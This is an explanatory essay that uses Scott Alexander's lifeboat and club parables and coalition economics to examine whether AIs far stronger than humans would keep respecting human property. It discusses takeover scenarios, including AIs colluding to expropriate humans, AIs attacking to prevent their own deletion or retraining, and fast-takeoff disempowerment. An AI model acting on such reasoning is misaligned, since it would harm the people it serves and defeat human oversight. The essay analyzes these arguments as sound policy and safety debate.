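# Scott Alexander's "Lifeboat Games and Backscratchers Clubs" and whether powerful AIs would keep humans in

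## What does the essay say?

"Lifeboat Games and Backscratchers Clubs" is an essay, told mostly in parables, about how people form groups by shutting somebody out. Scott Alexander published it on his blog, Astral Codex Ten, on July 11, 2024 (date from Scene Wiki's *Freemasons*, a page in an index of the blog's archive). The Astral Codex Ten Podcast released an audio reading, *Lifeboat Games And Backscratchers Clubs* (2024), on August 2. "Scott Alexander" is the pen name of a psychiatrist in the San Francisco Bay Area. According to Lewis-Kraus (2020), he had used it since 2013 on an earlier, influential blog, Slate Star Codex.

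The essay discusses racism, religion, ideology and how elites look after one another, but not AI. Its reasoning concerns what a strong group gains by excluding someone and how the members decide whom to exclude, so it also bears on whether AIs far stronger than people would keep respecting human property. Alexander has taken up that question in other writing.

### The lifeboat

In the essay, ten castaways have run out of food, with rescue weeks away, and agree to draw lots to decide which of them the others will eat. Before anyone draws, Albert shouts that they should all kill and eat Bob, and they do. Alexander calls this obvious, because each person has a 1 in 10 chance of dying under the lottery, but once Bob is named, the other nine have no chance of dying. Bob objects, but the other nine overrule him. Alexander is surprised that the shout contained no information, since everyone on the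 boat already knew that nine people can overpower one.

The nine survivors learn from this, so when they next need a victim, they all shout at once, each naming a different person, and nothing happens. Alexander calls this obvious too, and the reason is when a castaway calculates the chances of dying. With the original ten people, those chances are as follows.

| The situation | Albert | Bob | Each of the other eight |
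|---|---|---|---|
| They will draw lots | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |
| Albert will name someone at random, and has not yet | 0 | 1/9 | 1/9 |
| Albert has named Bob | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Someone will name a victim at random, and nobody knows who will do the naming | 1/10 | 1/10 | 1/10 |

Every row adds up to one death. If a castaway knows that Albert will do the naming, the lottery is the better deal, since 1/9 is worse than 1/10. If the caller is unknown, the castaway has a 1/10 chance of being the caller, and so of being safe, and a 9/10 chance of facing odds of 1/9, which multiplies out to 1/10 again. Shouting a name therefore improves on the lottery in advance only for the person who shouts, so everyone tries to be that person. (With nine left in the boat the fractions become 1/9 and 1/8, but the pattern is the same.)

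The lottery is vulnerable whoever the victim might be, because it leaves all ten castaways at risk, and any nine can make themselves safe by agreeing to eat the tenth. There are ten such coalitions, a coalition being a set of people who act together and can force an outcome on whoever is outside it. All ten offer their members complete safety. Once one has formed, it is stable. Bob can propose eating Charlotte instead, but the eight people he would need are already safe and gain nothing by changing sides. The castaways therefore have ten stable outcomes and no reason to prefer one victim to another, so whatever draws everyone's attention to the same person will decide who is eaten, however irrelevant it is.

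The morning after the failed round, eight of the nine castaways shout for Charlotte, the only blonde among them. Alexander stresses that nobody has anything against blondes. Her hair makes her a Schelling point, an option that people converge on without communicating because it stands out. The term is named after the economist Thomas Schelling. Alexander illustrates it with a game in which eleven people who cannot talk to each other each win a million dollars if they all pick the same number from a list. The list contains the numbers 1 to 7, with 93850618 in the middle. A sensible player picks 93850618, expecting the others to do the same.

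Charlotte had gone along with eating Bob. If she had looked one round ahead, she would have had a reason to defend the lottery, because once the group starts naming victims, whoever stands out next is in the most danger. Alexander's castaways only ever consider the current round. Defending the lottery might not have helped, since she and Bob would still have been two against eight.

Eight people remain, and everyone now understands that the way to win is to find a trait that puts them in the majority. Daniel proposes Erica, because she is Canadian and the rest are American. Erica proposes Frank, an Episcopalian among Methodists. Frank proposes Greg, who comes from a higher social class. Greg proposes Heather, who works in marketing while the others work in retail, and Heather proposes Iolanthe, who plays soccer while the others play basketball. All of these differences are real, but none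 stands out. Alexander writes that the choice would be easy if one of the eight were a twelve-foot green Martian, but that as things stand he does not know what happens next.

Alexander suggests that the story resembles racism. People justify racism by claiming, for example, that a race is inferior or is plotting something. He adds a reason that requires no belief about the victims: a majority that bands together to profit at a minority's expense will probably succeed. He thinks any coalition of 51 percent or more could do this, but that skin color makes it easier because everyone thinks of the same coalition at once and can see at a glance that they belong to it. He applies the same idea to nationalism and to religious and political conflict. He presents it as something the story makes him wonder about, and offers no historical evidence for it.

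### The clubs

The Coast Guard eventually picks up six survivors: Daniel, Erica, Frank, Greg, Heather and Iolanthe. Albert, who started it all, is among the dead. The rest of the essay is about the survivors after they return home.

Daniel founds the Backscratchers Club, whose members promise to favor one another over outsiders. An employer in the club hires members, a journalist writes flattering articles about them and harsh ones about everyone else, and a politician ignores constituents who have not joined. Membership is free, so the whole town joins at once. With no outsiders left, members have no advantage over anyone, and the club is a waste of time. Alexander calls this obvious, but only for a town of perfect economic actors, which Daniel's neighbors are because of a magic herb they grow. In a real town, he says, some people would stay out from stubbornness or principle, or because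 joining anything takes effort.

Erica concludes that the club failed because it had no drawbacks. Members of her Advanced Backscratchers Club pay her $100 a year, wear a silly purple hat at all times, and once a year ride naked on a gray horse around the tallest hill in town. Here Alexander says he cannot tell what would happen, and gives three possibilities:

- She promotes the club badly, and it attracts only a few friendless people and some who like purple hats.
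- She promotes it so well that nobody can get ahead without joining. The holdouts give in, and the town is back where Daniel's was, with added rituals and a rich Erica.
- She does moderately well, and the people left out grow angry enough to found an Anti-Backscratchers Coalition that discriminates in the opposite direction, until the two sides reach some sort of balance.

Frank's version is the Orphan Support Club. It also has annual dues of $100, an event on the hill and a purple membership badge, in this case a ribbon. It has no rule about favoring members, only the hint that a decent person would rather help someone who cares about orphans than someone who refused to join. The good cause attracts a natural first group of supporters, and outsiders have to think a little before they see the club as a threat. But if the hint is too subtle, some members won't realize that they are meant to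 help each other, and the club must spend at least some effort on orphans. Alexander says that Frank's club takes over the world and that this, again, is obvious. Elsewhere in the essay he gives an argument when he calls something obvious, but here he lists two advantages and two disadvantages without weighing them, so the word reads more like a joke.

Alexander compares simple clubs of this kind to the Elks, the Rotaries and the Freemasons, and more elaborate ones to cults, religions and ideologies. He thinks movements practice favoritism but also pursue their stated goals and, as he had argued in an earlier essay, sort people socially.

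The last three castaways have to succeed in a world that Frank's club already runs. Greg, a third-rate academic, accuses his college's administrators of neglecting orphans. Newspapers, city councillors and students who belong to the club take his side, and he ends up on the board of trustees. He repays them with bogus research showing that orphans starve where the club has no friends in office. Heather has a harder problem, because everyone around her already supports orphans. On Erica's advice, she makes support difficult again by declaring that nobody may use "orphan" as a metaphor, as in "orphan drugs". About half of people cannot or will not change how they speak. The rest see a chance to rise above them, and Heather wins.

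Iolanthe adopts an orphan and urges everyone to do the same. Alexander says he cannot predict what happens here either. Others might follow her and end the orphan crisis, praise her and carry on as before, or see her as a threat and invent reasons why adoption harms orphans. He would rather be in Heather's position, because her followers only have to change how they speak, and adopting an orphan is a lot to ask of people who joined to get ahead. Alexander compares this scenario to any Establishment, whether the medieval Church, the conservative elite of mid-century America or the progressive elite of today. Members of an elite would find it hard to organize direct favors for one another, but they can all support the same ideology. If outsiders find that ideology hard to master, supporting it amounts to supporting each other.

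### What economists had already worked out

Alexander ends by saying that sociologists must have studied this, but that he had trouble finding them and would like readers to tell him who they are. Two of the closest matches come from economics.

Caselli and Coleman's *On the Theory of Ethnic Conflict* (2013) starts from a problem the castaways don't have, since Bob can't come back for a share once the others have eaten him. A group that has seized a country's land, minerals or government jobs has to keep excluding the losers, who will try to slip in among the winners, which Caselli and Coleman call passing. Each person who succeeds makes everyone else's share smaller. Caselli and Coleman propose that conflict so often follows ethnic lines because traits like skin color are hard to shed, which makes it easier to keep the losers out of the winning group.

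In their model, each member of the stronger group has an income *y* that nobody can take away. A common resource yields *z* per head of the population. In peace, everybody shares it, and each member of the stronger group gets *y* + *z*. If the group seizes the resource, repression destroys a fraction δ of all income, and the members divide what is left of the resource among themselves. Each then gets (1 − δ)(*y* + *z*/*n*), where *n* is the fraction of the population that belongs to the group after others have passed into it. People on the losing side keep passing into the group until the share they would gain, *z*/*n*, falls to the cost of changing identity, which the model sets as a proportion of their income.

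An invented example shows how much the outcome depends on that cost. Each person's own income is 1, the common resource is worth 0.5 per person, and seizure destroys a tenth of all income.

| Case | Final size of the stronger group | Income of each original member |
|---|---|---|
| Peace | 60% of the population | 1.50 |
| Seizure, passing impossible | 60% | 1.65 |
| Seizure, passing costs 80% of income | 62.5% | 1.62 |
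| Seizure, passing costs 60% of income | 83% | 1.44 |
| Seizure by a group that starts at 80%, passing impossible | 80% | 1.46 |

A group that can keep the losers out does well by seizing the resource, even if a few of them get in. If losers can pass as members easily enough, the group expects many newcomers and leaves the resource alone. A bigger prize does not always make the losers worse off. When the prize, *z*, is very large, so many losers would pass that the group no longer gains from seizing it. In the model, exploitation therefore occurs only at middling values of *z*. If passing is impossible, a very large prize no longer deters the group.

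This supports Alexander's hunch about color-coded coalitions and gives it a better foundation. On the lifeboat, blonde hair matters because everyone notices it at the same moment. Caselli and Coleman ask instead whether the trait will still mark the loser next year, and Charlotte could have dyed her hair. They quote the political scientist Donald Horowitz on seventeenth-century North America, where the English at first called themselves Christians and the Africans they enslaved heathens. After about 1680, "white" and "black" replaced those terms, because some of the enslaved had become Christians and baptism might have offered a way out of bondage. Religion had been conspicuous enough to organize around but was too easy to change. They also suggest that height seldom divides societies because most people are of middling height, so any cutoff would misclassify many of them. Rwanda's killers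 did use height in 1994, along with other physical features, and murdered many tall Hutus by mistake.

The model also shows where the parable is wrong about group size. Nine castaways against one is the best arrangement on a boat that needs a single victim, but people dividing a resource want as few partners as they can manage with. In the last row of the table, a group of 80 percent loses by a seizure that would have benefited a group of 60 percent. If seizure destroys a tenth of income, a group of 90 percent can never gain from it, however rich the resource. In Alexander's parable, the majority loses nothing by overpowering Bob. The stronger group also need not be the larger one. Caselli and Coleman count the white minority of apartheid South Africa as the stronger group because its wealth gave it more force.

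Finally, Bob does not fight back effectively. In a second version of the model, the weaker side can resist, which saves part of the resource but causes far more destruction. Some strong groups then leave a weaker group in peace, while others attack first because they fear what the weaker group would do if they relaxed. Neither side can make a binding promise, and the model leaves out bargains in which the weak give up part of their share in exchange for safety. The closest parallel in Alexander's essay is Erica's Anti-Backscratchers Coalition.

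The evidence that the theory explains real conflicts is suggestive at best. Caselli and Coleman acknowledge that few studies test it directly, since nobody had systematically measured how hard it is to pass from one group to another. The most helpful result they cite is from Desmet and colleagues, who found that divisions between languages that separated long ago predict conflict, while more recent divisions do not. Older splits do make passing harder, but they may also come with other differences between peoples. Caselli and Coleman picked the historical cases to illustrate the theory.

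The idea behind Erica's bylaws is older than the essay. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, Iannaccone (1992) tried to explain why religious groups with strange demands and apparently wasteful prohibitions keep thriving. He treats religion as a club good, meaning a benefit that members produce together, can keep from outsiders, and enjoy more when other members participate more fully. Such a group attracts free riders, who enjoy the benefit but contribute little. Iannaccone shows that rational members can be better off under rules that stigmatize them or demand sacrifice, and he also applies the argument to fraternities, communes, political parties, work groups and families.

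The rules work because they burden some members more than others. Suppose each member has ten tokens to divide between the group and a private account, and a rule cuts the return on the private account from 1 to 0.7 per token. A member who meant to keep all ten tokens loses three, while one who meant to give them all to the group loses nothing. A purple hat works similarly, since it mainly bothers people who spend their time among non-members. Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues tested this in a laboratory, where no creed or community could explain the result. Their subjects divided money between a group and their own accounts, and could choose to join groups in which private investment paid less. Free riders tended to turn those groups down, and the lower private return also encouraged those who joined to contribute more.

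So Erica was right that a pointless burden can make a club work, though the hat contributes more than the $100, since free riders and devoted members pay the same amount. But Alexander's clubs, unlike Iannaccone's, produce only favoritism, which is worthless without outsiders to disfavor, so Daniel's club collapses when everyone joins. A choir or a mutual insurance fund would survive if the whole town joined, provided the members kept singing or paying in. How far the parable applies to a real group therefore depends on how much of its members' benefit comes from disadvantaging other people.

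Alexander came close to Iannaccone's argument four months later. In a post of November 14, 2024, which Scene Wiki quotes at length, he describes the mystery cults of the Roman world as mutual-aid societies whose initiations kept freeloaders out, and he refers readers back to the backscratchers. The post is mainly about early Christianity, which competed with the cults and outgrew them even though Christians also helped outsiders. They gave charity to pagans and nursed them through plagues at the risk of their own lives. Alexander suggests that this kindness may have been good advertising, but he counts that among his "weak theories" and says he does not really know why it worked.

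## Why might law and property protect humans from stronger AIs?

The lottery on Alexander's lifeboat failed as a law because the nine people who overrode it lost nothing by doing so. In a large economy, people who break the law to harm one group usually still need it to deal with each other. This difference is a large part of why the economist Robin Hanson thinks humans could live safely alongside far stronger machines, even ones that do not share their values.

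### A country to retire in

Hanson made the case in "Prefer Law to Values", a blog post that the podcast host Richard Hanania dates to October 10, 2009 in *Robin Hanson Says You're Going to Live*. Most of Hanson's undergraduates had just told him they wanted future robots to be weak and to stay below them in status. At a workshop the weekend before, about two dozen specialists had mostly agreed that robots must have the right values. Hanson thought both groups had missed what matters most.

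Hanson asks readers to imagine that they have to leave their country and choose another. They would want cheap goods, buyers for their skills, and protection from theft and violence. Hardly anyone would look for a country where the people are stupid and sickly, or choose one by its answers to a survey of values. Retirees would care less about finding buyers for their skills, but they would still want the protection. Hanson compares working emigrants to humans before robots become vastly more capable, when law-abiding robots would make good trading partners. He compares retirees to humans afterward, when they would have little to sell, live on what they own, and mostly need robots to respect property. He expects that world to be rich enough to give them a comfortable place, if not a central one.

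He says the law would protect humans only if the robots also used it to keep the peace among themselves. Retirees abroad are fairly safe if the courts that guard their savings also guard everyone else's, because the locals cannot wreck those courts without hurting themselves. If robots had one legal system for their own disputes and another for dealing with humans, they could drop the second without hurting themselves.

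If engineers can make robots obey the law, they can presumably give them good values too. Law is therefore the better safeguard only if robots would still obey it if their values turned out bad, which requires them to have their own reasons to uphold it.

Hanson suggested one in a later podcast with the economist James Miller. By Miller's account, Hanson argued that a group that sets out to eliminate others and take their resources is hard to form, because its members must trust each other not to do the same again after winning. The French revolutionaries, for instance, turned on one another. Miller's own example is a plan to kill everyone over 80 and share out their property. The plotters can promise to do it only once, but nobody has much reason to believe them. Any plotter who lives long enough will turn 80, so they may all be safer if they leave the old alone.

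Hanson assumes that there will be many AIs of similar strength. He told Hanania that if a million of them existed, each would have to reckon with all the others. He also pointed out that corporations are already more capable than any individual and constantly improve themselves, yet none has taken over the world. He sees a less than 1 percent chance that the world will end through a fast takeoff, a jump from roughly human-level AI to overwhelming superiority within, say, days or months. The comparison with corporations is a good reason to doubt that one AI could overpower the rest, but it doesn't show that a million AIs would refrain from robbing humans together. That depends entirely on how much they fear each other. Even so, Hanson expects artificial life to take over the planet eventually.

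### Fear of being next

Guive Assadi's blog post *The case for AI property rights*, last edited in January 2026, develops the argument in much more detail. Assadi is chief of staff at Mechanize, a company that sells training environments to AI labs. He proposes giving property rights to AIs whose goals persist from one situation to the next, which in his view excludes current models. Such AIs could refuse work, earn wages, sign contracts and own land or shares. Humans could no longer own AIs, but they could own anything else, including the companies that build AIs. Assadi intends his argument to hold even if human labor becomes worthless and all humans live on income from property.

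He thinks AIs would go on paying these rentiers because of what expropriation (taking a group's property by force or by changing the law, without compensation) would do to everyone else:

1. A coalition of AIs seizes everything humans own.
2. Every remaining owner sees that a strong enough coalition can do this, and fears being next.
3. Frightened owners work and invest less, so even an AI that nobody robs finds less to buy.
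4. AIs that foresee all this leave human property alone, even if taking it would be easy.

Assadi's example is Alaska. He estimates, without giving a source, that its total wealth apart from federal property is roughly $1 trillion. The other 49 states could amend the Constitution to strip Alaskans of their rights, and would easily win a war against them. Assadi grants that other Americans care about Alaskans, but he thinks they hold back mainly because taking Alaskans' wealth would damage everyone's trust in property.

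His example of a government that did abolish property is War Communism, the Bolshevik policy of 1918 to 1921. The Bolsheviks nationalized industry without compensation, requisitioned crops and banned private trade. In episode 48 of AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI risk, Assadi said that industrial output fell by 80 percent, urban wages by about two-thirds and the grain harvest by 40 percent, while Moscow and Petrograd lost almost 60 percent of their people. Russia was also fighting a civil war right after a world war, so confiscation cannot explain the whole collapse. A bigger problem with the example is that the Bolsheviks took property from the people who ran the farms and factories. Their failure is strong evidence that an economy suffers when its producers lose their property, but weak evidence about what happens when only people who produce nothing lose theirs.

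Assadi thinks humans have no instinct to respect property, so AIs would not need one either. Hunter-gatherers typically expect a successful hunter to share the kill, and they ridicule, shun and sometimes murder one who refuses. He sees secure property as a solution to a coordination problem, and thinks the agents in any large economy will want such a solution. Hunter-gatherers also show that a coalition can keep taking from its most productive members for a very long time, at least where there is little to invest in.

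Filan's main objection was that AIs could expropriate humans without threatening one another. Assadi had asked him to imagine three types of AI, ranging from A, the weakest, to C, the best, all doing useful work. If the others moved against humans, Assadi said, type A would see that it was next in line. Filan answered that the AIs could take from those who produce nothing and spare anyone who produces something, however little. "Take only from the useless" would be as clear a Schelling point as "take from nobody", and type A would be safe under it.

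Assadi replied that better AIs will eventually make the A type obsolete, and it will then be living on its savings, as the humans were. If it has helped establish that the idle can lose everything, it has put those savings at risk. The B and C types can each expect the same in turn. Like the plotters against the over-80s, they would be attacking a group that they all expect to join.

Filan accepted that this could work, and he and Assadi then looked for the assumptions behind it. One is that AI keeps improving after humans have become obsolete. If it reached a limit, the best AIs would have nothing to fear from newer ones. Assadi suggested that changing fashions might still put old AIs out of work, but called this very speculative. Another assumption is that owners cannot upgrade old AIs forever. Assadi asked why, if they could, they couldn't upgrade humans as well. Filan thought AIs would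 be easier to upgrade because engineers can design them for it, while evolution did not design brains that way.

Another weakness of the reply is that an A-type AI that cares only about its goals could leave its savings to a newer AI with the same goals, so the fortune would never belong to an idle owner. A paperclip maximizer, the standard example of an AI with a single strange aim, would not need to spend the money on its own retirement as long as someone kept using it to buy paperclips.

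Assadi argues that even AIs that never expect to become obsolete would still depend on weaker AIs, which might strike or demand higher wages if they saw humans robbed. Filan imagined the best AIs doing 60 percent of the work and weaker ones 40 percent. The best could kill the rest and run copies of themselves on the captured computers, so conquest would tempt them more than conquering Alaska would tempt Americans. Assadi responded that the victims could wreck the computers first. He added that small, cheap models may always be the best choice for simple, repetitive jobs, in which case the winners would have to build new ones. Filan thought it was an open question how easily the computers could be destroyed, and Assadi largely agreed.

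They also discussed why anyone would build an AI that could keep its own wages. Filan had earlier wondered whether AI rights were a disguised proposal to pause AI development. Assadi thinks companies would still build such AIs if they were confident that the AIs would choose to hand over their wages. That would give companies a commercial reason to solve alignment, the problem of giving AIs the goals their makers intend. The law could also grant the company a share of the AI's earnings. But Filan said that property rights seem much less important if companies can make AIs that willingly give away their wages. Assadi answered that later generations of AIs will drift away from the values of the first, and that humans will need the protection of property by then.

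Assadi concedes that none of this restrains a single AI that rapidly outgrows everyone else, since no other agents would be left to draw lessons from what it did. He gives a 5 to 10 percent chance to a software intelligence explosion, in which AIs improve AI software ever faster on a fixed stock of chips. Whether that happens depends on how many times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of total research effort. Progress speeds up if that number is above one and fizzles out if it is below. Assadi thinks there is about an even chance that the recent figure is above one, but he expects it to be lower when researchers cannot add chips or outside data. He called the available estimates extremely noisy and noted that the best models at the time still struggled to book a flight.

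### How much fear would be enough?

A simple hypothetical example shows how large the risk of later losses would have to be to deter an AI from seizing human wealth. Humans own a share *h* of all wealth. The AIs seize it and divide it in proportion to what each already has, so an AI with wealth *w* now has *w*/(1 − *h*). But the seizure also creates a chance *q* that this AI, which was otherwise safe, later loses everything. On average it ends up with (1 − *q*) × *w*/(1 − *h*), which is more than *w* only if *q* is smaller than *h*.

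| Humans' share of all wealth (*h*) | What an AI with 100 has after the seizure | Seizure pays if the added risk (*q*) is below |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 111 | 10% |
| 90% | 1,000 | 90% |

If humans own a tenth of everything, an AI gains 11 percent by joining in robbing them, and a one-in-ten risk of being ruined later is enough to cancel that gain. If humans own nine-tenths, the AI becomes ten times richer, so it should join in unless it is nearly certain to be ruined later. The Alaska example therefore makes this protection look stronger than it would be for humans at first. Even at $1 trillion, Alaska holds less than 1 percent of American wealth, so even a slight fear of being robbed next would deter others from robbing it. Humans would own nearly everything when AIs first received property rights.

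Filan in effect objects that *q* is close to zero for any AI that works, and Assadi replies that obsolescence raises it again. Neither offers a way to estimate *q*.

The calculation leaves out lost output. If the seizure destroyed a tenth of all wealth, AIs could not profit from robbing humans who owned a tenth, even with no later risk. If it destroyed 80 percent, the fall that Assadi gives for Russian industry, robbing humans who owned 90 percent would still double each AI's wealth, and would be profitable on average as long as *q* stayed below 50 percent. The calculation also leaves out losses from fighting, which Assadi thinks could be considerable, since weak groups often do serious damage before they lose. Finally, it assumes that AIs care only about the average result, but an AI that especially dreaded ruin would need better odds before robbing humans.

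### Peace through trade

Fear of being next thus gives humans little protection while they own most of the wealth, but AIs may still want to hire them in that period. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), by Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, bases its argument on this possibility. Salib is a law professor at the University of Houston, and Goldstein is a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong. Like Assadi, they would let AIs make contracts and own property, and they add the right to sue over injuries. In episode *44* of Filan's podcast AXRP (2025), Salib explained that they want to draw out the intuition that how AIs treat people will depend significantly on how people treat AIs.

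At present, AIs are their makers' property. A company that discovers its AI is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from the intended ones, has a strong reason to delete or retrain it. A capable AI can foresee that and has a strong reason to prevent it. Salib and Goldstein describe this standoff with the following payoffs, with the AIs' listed first. "Attack" means trying to disempower the other side permanently.

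| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 / 1,000 | 5,000 / 0 |
| AIs leave humans alone | 0 / 5,000 | 3,000 / 3,000 |

Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 rather than 0 if the other attacks, and 5,000 rather than 3,000 if the other stays peaceful. In this prisoner's dilemma, both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, when they could have had 3,000 each in peace. The numbers are arbitrary, and only their order affects the result.

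A treaty would not solve the problem, because after a successful attack no court would remain to enforce it. Giving AIs only a right not to be deleted would not solve it either. Whatever AIs gained from that right, humans would lose, so AIs would expect humans to revoke it one day. Salib and Goldstein instead propose small, enforceable deals, such as computing time in exchange for a vaccine. In their model, each deal is worth 3 to each side, and an attack ends all future deals. After 1,667 deals, each side has earned more than the 5,000 it could have gained by striking first.

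They leave out discounting, which means valuing later gains less than earlier ones, and say that including it would generally just mean that more deals were needed. That is true only if the discount is tiny. If each deal counts for 0.1 percent less than the one before, even an endless series is worth only 3,000 in total, and striking first is still the better choice. With thousands of deals a day, the discount per deal would be tiny, but an impatient AI might still strike first.

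Even in the favorable case, trade does not remove the danger of war, because if either side expects an attack, its best response is still to attack first. Salib and Goldstein argue that granting AIs rights would also reduce this danger by signaling that humans mean to cooperate.

Their argument depends on humans having something to sell, and they say that AI rights will not keep humans safe once human labor is worthless to AIs. They think that could take a long time because of comparative advantage. In their example, Alice is a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She pays Betty $300 to do them, although Betty takes twice as long, because half an hour of Alice's time is worth $500. In the same way, an AI that is short of computer chips might hire humans to look after its servers and save its chips for more valuable work. Humans can live without those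 chips but not without energy, so an AI that was short of energy would do best to seize the supply and let humans "starve in the dark".

The two arguments fail under different conditions. Assadi's still applies when humans have nothing to sell, but it requires many AIs that are wary of one another. Salib and Goldstein's doesn't require rivalry among AIs, because they treat all AIs as a single player. They think this may be close to the truth when the first human-level system arrives. Neither argument shows that humans with nothing to sell would be safe from a single dominant AI.

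Rights could also make matters worse, and Salib and Goldstein spell out when. Three things would all have to be true:

- The AI that receives rights is moderately powerful, too strong for humans to control reliably but not strong enough to defeat them at little cost.
- It can use its rights to become significantly more powerful.
- It gains so much power that it no longer has anything to fear from a war or to gain from trade.

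In that case, rights would only have postponed the conflict until humans were certain to lose it. Salib and Goldstein would guard against this by attaching duties to the rights, such as bans on buying weapons and on self-improvement without human oversight. They also suggest that humans keep a way to hurt AIs, such as a system that could cripple the production of advanced chips in an emergency.

They conclude that AI rights, if they make any difference, are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it. But their model makes war practically certain without rights, so rights could hardly make it more likely. The conclusion is less secure if the starting point is milder than a prisoner's dilemma, which they acknowledge is possible. They would not give AIs the human right to reproduce, because AIs that could easily coordinate with many copies of themselves might no longer have a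 reason to keep the peace.

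## Could AIs form a coalition that leaves humans out?

Assadi's argument works only if AIs see the robbery of humans as a warning that they could be robbed too. They would not see it that way if they were sure the robbery would stop with humans, and the lifeboat game suggests how they could be sure.

### The dividing line

After eating Bob and then Charlotte, the castaways were stuck, because nobody left in the boat stood out as a twelve-foot green Martian would have. Humans could stand out in that way to AIs, since everyone already distinguishes the two. After excluding humans, the AIs might find that no other difference was as clear, in which case the added risk *q* from the earlier example would be close to zero. Humans also cannot pass as AIs, so by Caselli and Coleman's reasoning, the winners would not have to share with newcomers. All this is an inference from Alexander's story, which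 has no AIs in it.

Assadi's best answer to Filan is that every AI will one day be obsolete and living on its savings. The inference also gets around this answer, because no AI will ever become human. An AI worried about its own obsolescence has to guess whether the others will conclude from the robbery that the idle can lose everything or that humans can, since both conclusions fit what happened equally well.

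Assadi doubts that a natural boundary is enough to start a fight. He writes that most ways of dividing the world never lead to war, and that wars are seldom wars of extermination. He traces the exceptions to irrational ideology, or to forces that one side had built as a deterrent and then used to stay credible. He sees no reason why such a conflict should set AIs against humans, since the sides could instead be mixed coalitions of humans and AIs or, later on, rival coalitions of AIs. He also doesn't find today's models alien, since most of the leading ones seem to him to have values closer to his own than the average person's are.

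This answers the fear of war better than the fear of theft, since a coalition could take human property by changing the law. The point about mixed coalitions is stronger. An AI that manages an American company's money may have more in common with the company's human shareholders than with a Chinese rival's AI. AIs also have labels at least as obvious as hair color, such as a maker's name and a version number. Once the humans had lost everything, AIs could easily use a category like "all models older than version 6" to pick the next victims.

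Persecutors also change whom they target. Assadi gives the example of Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who wrote "First they came". Niemöller supported Hitler at first and did not object to discrimination against Jews. He turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of recent Jewish ancestry, some of them in his own congregation. The equivalent among AIs might be digital copies of human brains, or AIs that work closely with people, which would have the most reason to defend humans.

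Assadi thinks the line between humans and AIs would stand out because AIs were denied rights. If the law treats every AI as property, all AIs share a grievance against humans. He cites Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines, who had led the formerly enslaved to independence, ordered the killing of the French in 1804. Rights would remove the grievance, but humans and AIs would still be plainly different, just as Charlotte was different from the others in the boat despite having the same rights.

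### Trust between AIs

A coalition of AIs would also have to hold together after it won. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), think AIs would be far better at this than people. In *Won't AIs need the rule of law?*, a page of the book's online supplement, they start by doubting that many AIs of similar strength will exist. One AI might use a breakthrough to dominate the rest, or several might build a single successor to represent their combined goals.

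Even if many AIs remained separate, they might be able to inspect a partner's mind to see whether it would steal. If that proved difficult, they could redesign themselves to be easier to read, or jointly supervise the construction of another AI that they all trusted. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, humans could not join such a deal because they would be unable to propose a trustworthy design of their own, or to tell an honest design from one that would cheat them.

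Yudkowsky made a similar case on Twitter to Adam D'Angelo, a co-founder of Quora. D'Angelo had asked for the strongest arguments against the idea that a balance of power among AIs could keep the law working. Yudkowsky answered that superintelligences able to verify each other's intentions, or to build systems that they all trust, form "a natural coalition that excludes mammals". They would have a balance of power, but humans would not be part of it. D'Angelo pointed out that prosecutors and defense lawyers share a jargon and deal with each other more regularly than with the citizens they represent, yet the system mostly works. Yudkowsky said that lawyers cannot casually exterminate everyone else. D'Angelo replied that they would not want to even if they could. Yudkowsky agreed, but said that building even one AI that could exterminate everyone else and would not want to is the alignment problem.

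By the end, their disagreement had shifted from whether AIs could cooperate to what AIs would want. D'Angelo's example also depends on lawyers needing clients, so it applies better while AIs still earn their living from humans.

Assadi expects AIs to coordinate better than people do, but he thinks even perfectly rational parties may be unable to prove their capabilities without giving away an advantage, or to bind their future selves to a bargain. Inspecting minds would help, but neural networks are opaque even to themselves, and are more like brains than like software whose behavior an engineer can prove. One party might also hide a back door in a jointly built enforcer, which Assadi calls a treaty bot. He argues that as long as AIs have to predict each other's behavior from past behavior, they will have reason to protect their reputations by leaving human property alone.

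But a coalition against humans might not need much trust. The castaways needed none to eat Bob, their first victim. Trust matters afterward, when each member wants to know whether it is safe. To judge that, the AIs would only need to know whether an AI that robs humans would also rob AIs, which requires less than a complete understanding of each other. In AXRP's *Guive Assadi on AI Property Rights*, Assadi told Filan that before starting a business with someone, he would like to simulate that person in a thousand situations and look for fraud. AIs could test copies of each other this way, although the test would fail if the copy could tell it was in a simulation.

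Filan also thought it would be a strange coincidence if humans had already discovered every major way of coordinating. Assadi replied that some AIs would probably miss the next advance in coordination too, which would give them reason to worry about how the others treated those left behind.

His concession about a fast takeoff also applies to groups of AIs. He told Filan that property rights would do little to restrain a well-coordinated society of AIs that very rapidly overtook the rest of the world economy, because that society would not depend on anyone else. He sees a 5 to 10 percent risk of something like human extinction or enslavement even if AIs receive property rights, largely because such a takeoff is possible. Without those rights, he thinks the risk may be twice as high.

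### Hens, mice and pigs

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that AIs would need much reassurance. They argue that an AI could take human property while respecting the property of other AIs, and that the other AIs would see no contradiction, just as nobody thinks a man is a thief because he takes eggs from a hen in his barn.

Yudkowsky and Soares also imagine a city whose laws let mice make all the big decisions by running over a board with the options written on it. The mice own most of the property, and the human residents have to obey them. Yudkowsky and Soares predict that the humans would end up with nearly all the power, because the city is so far from any stable state, but they do not say when the arrangement would collapse or what would replace it.

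Assadi borrows his reply from the AI researcher Katja Grace, who argued that people do not trade with ants mainly because they cannot communicate with them. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, for example, if they could understand an offer. Humans can understand offers from AIs, but Filan wondered whether that would be enough, since AIs might organize themselves in ways that humans understand no better than ants understand a joint-stock company. Assadi answered that the economy already contains such gaps in understanding. Someone who sells ice cream on the beach may never understand Amazon's corporate structure or its software, yet Amazon does not seize the ice cream. He thinks the weaker party can take part at whatever level it understands, as long as both sides started out in the same property system.

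But Amazon answers to a government that could punish it, and that government is elected by people who are much more like the ice cream seller than like Amazon. The example is reassuring about AIs only if something stronger than the AIs protects humans, or if the AIs have their own reasons to protect them, which is the point in dispute. Grace's argument also explains why people don't buy eggs from hens, but it doesn't explain why nobody is alarmed when people take the eggs.

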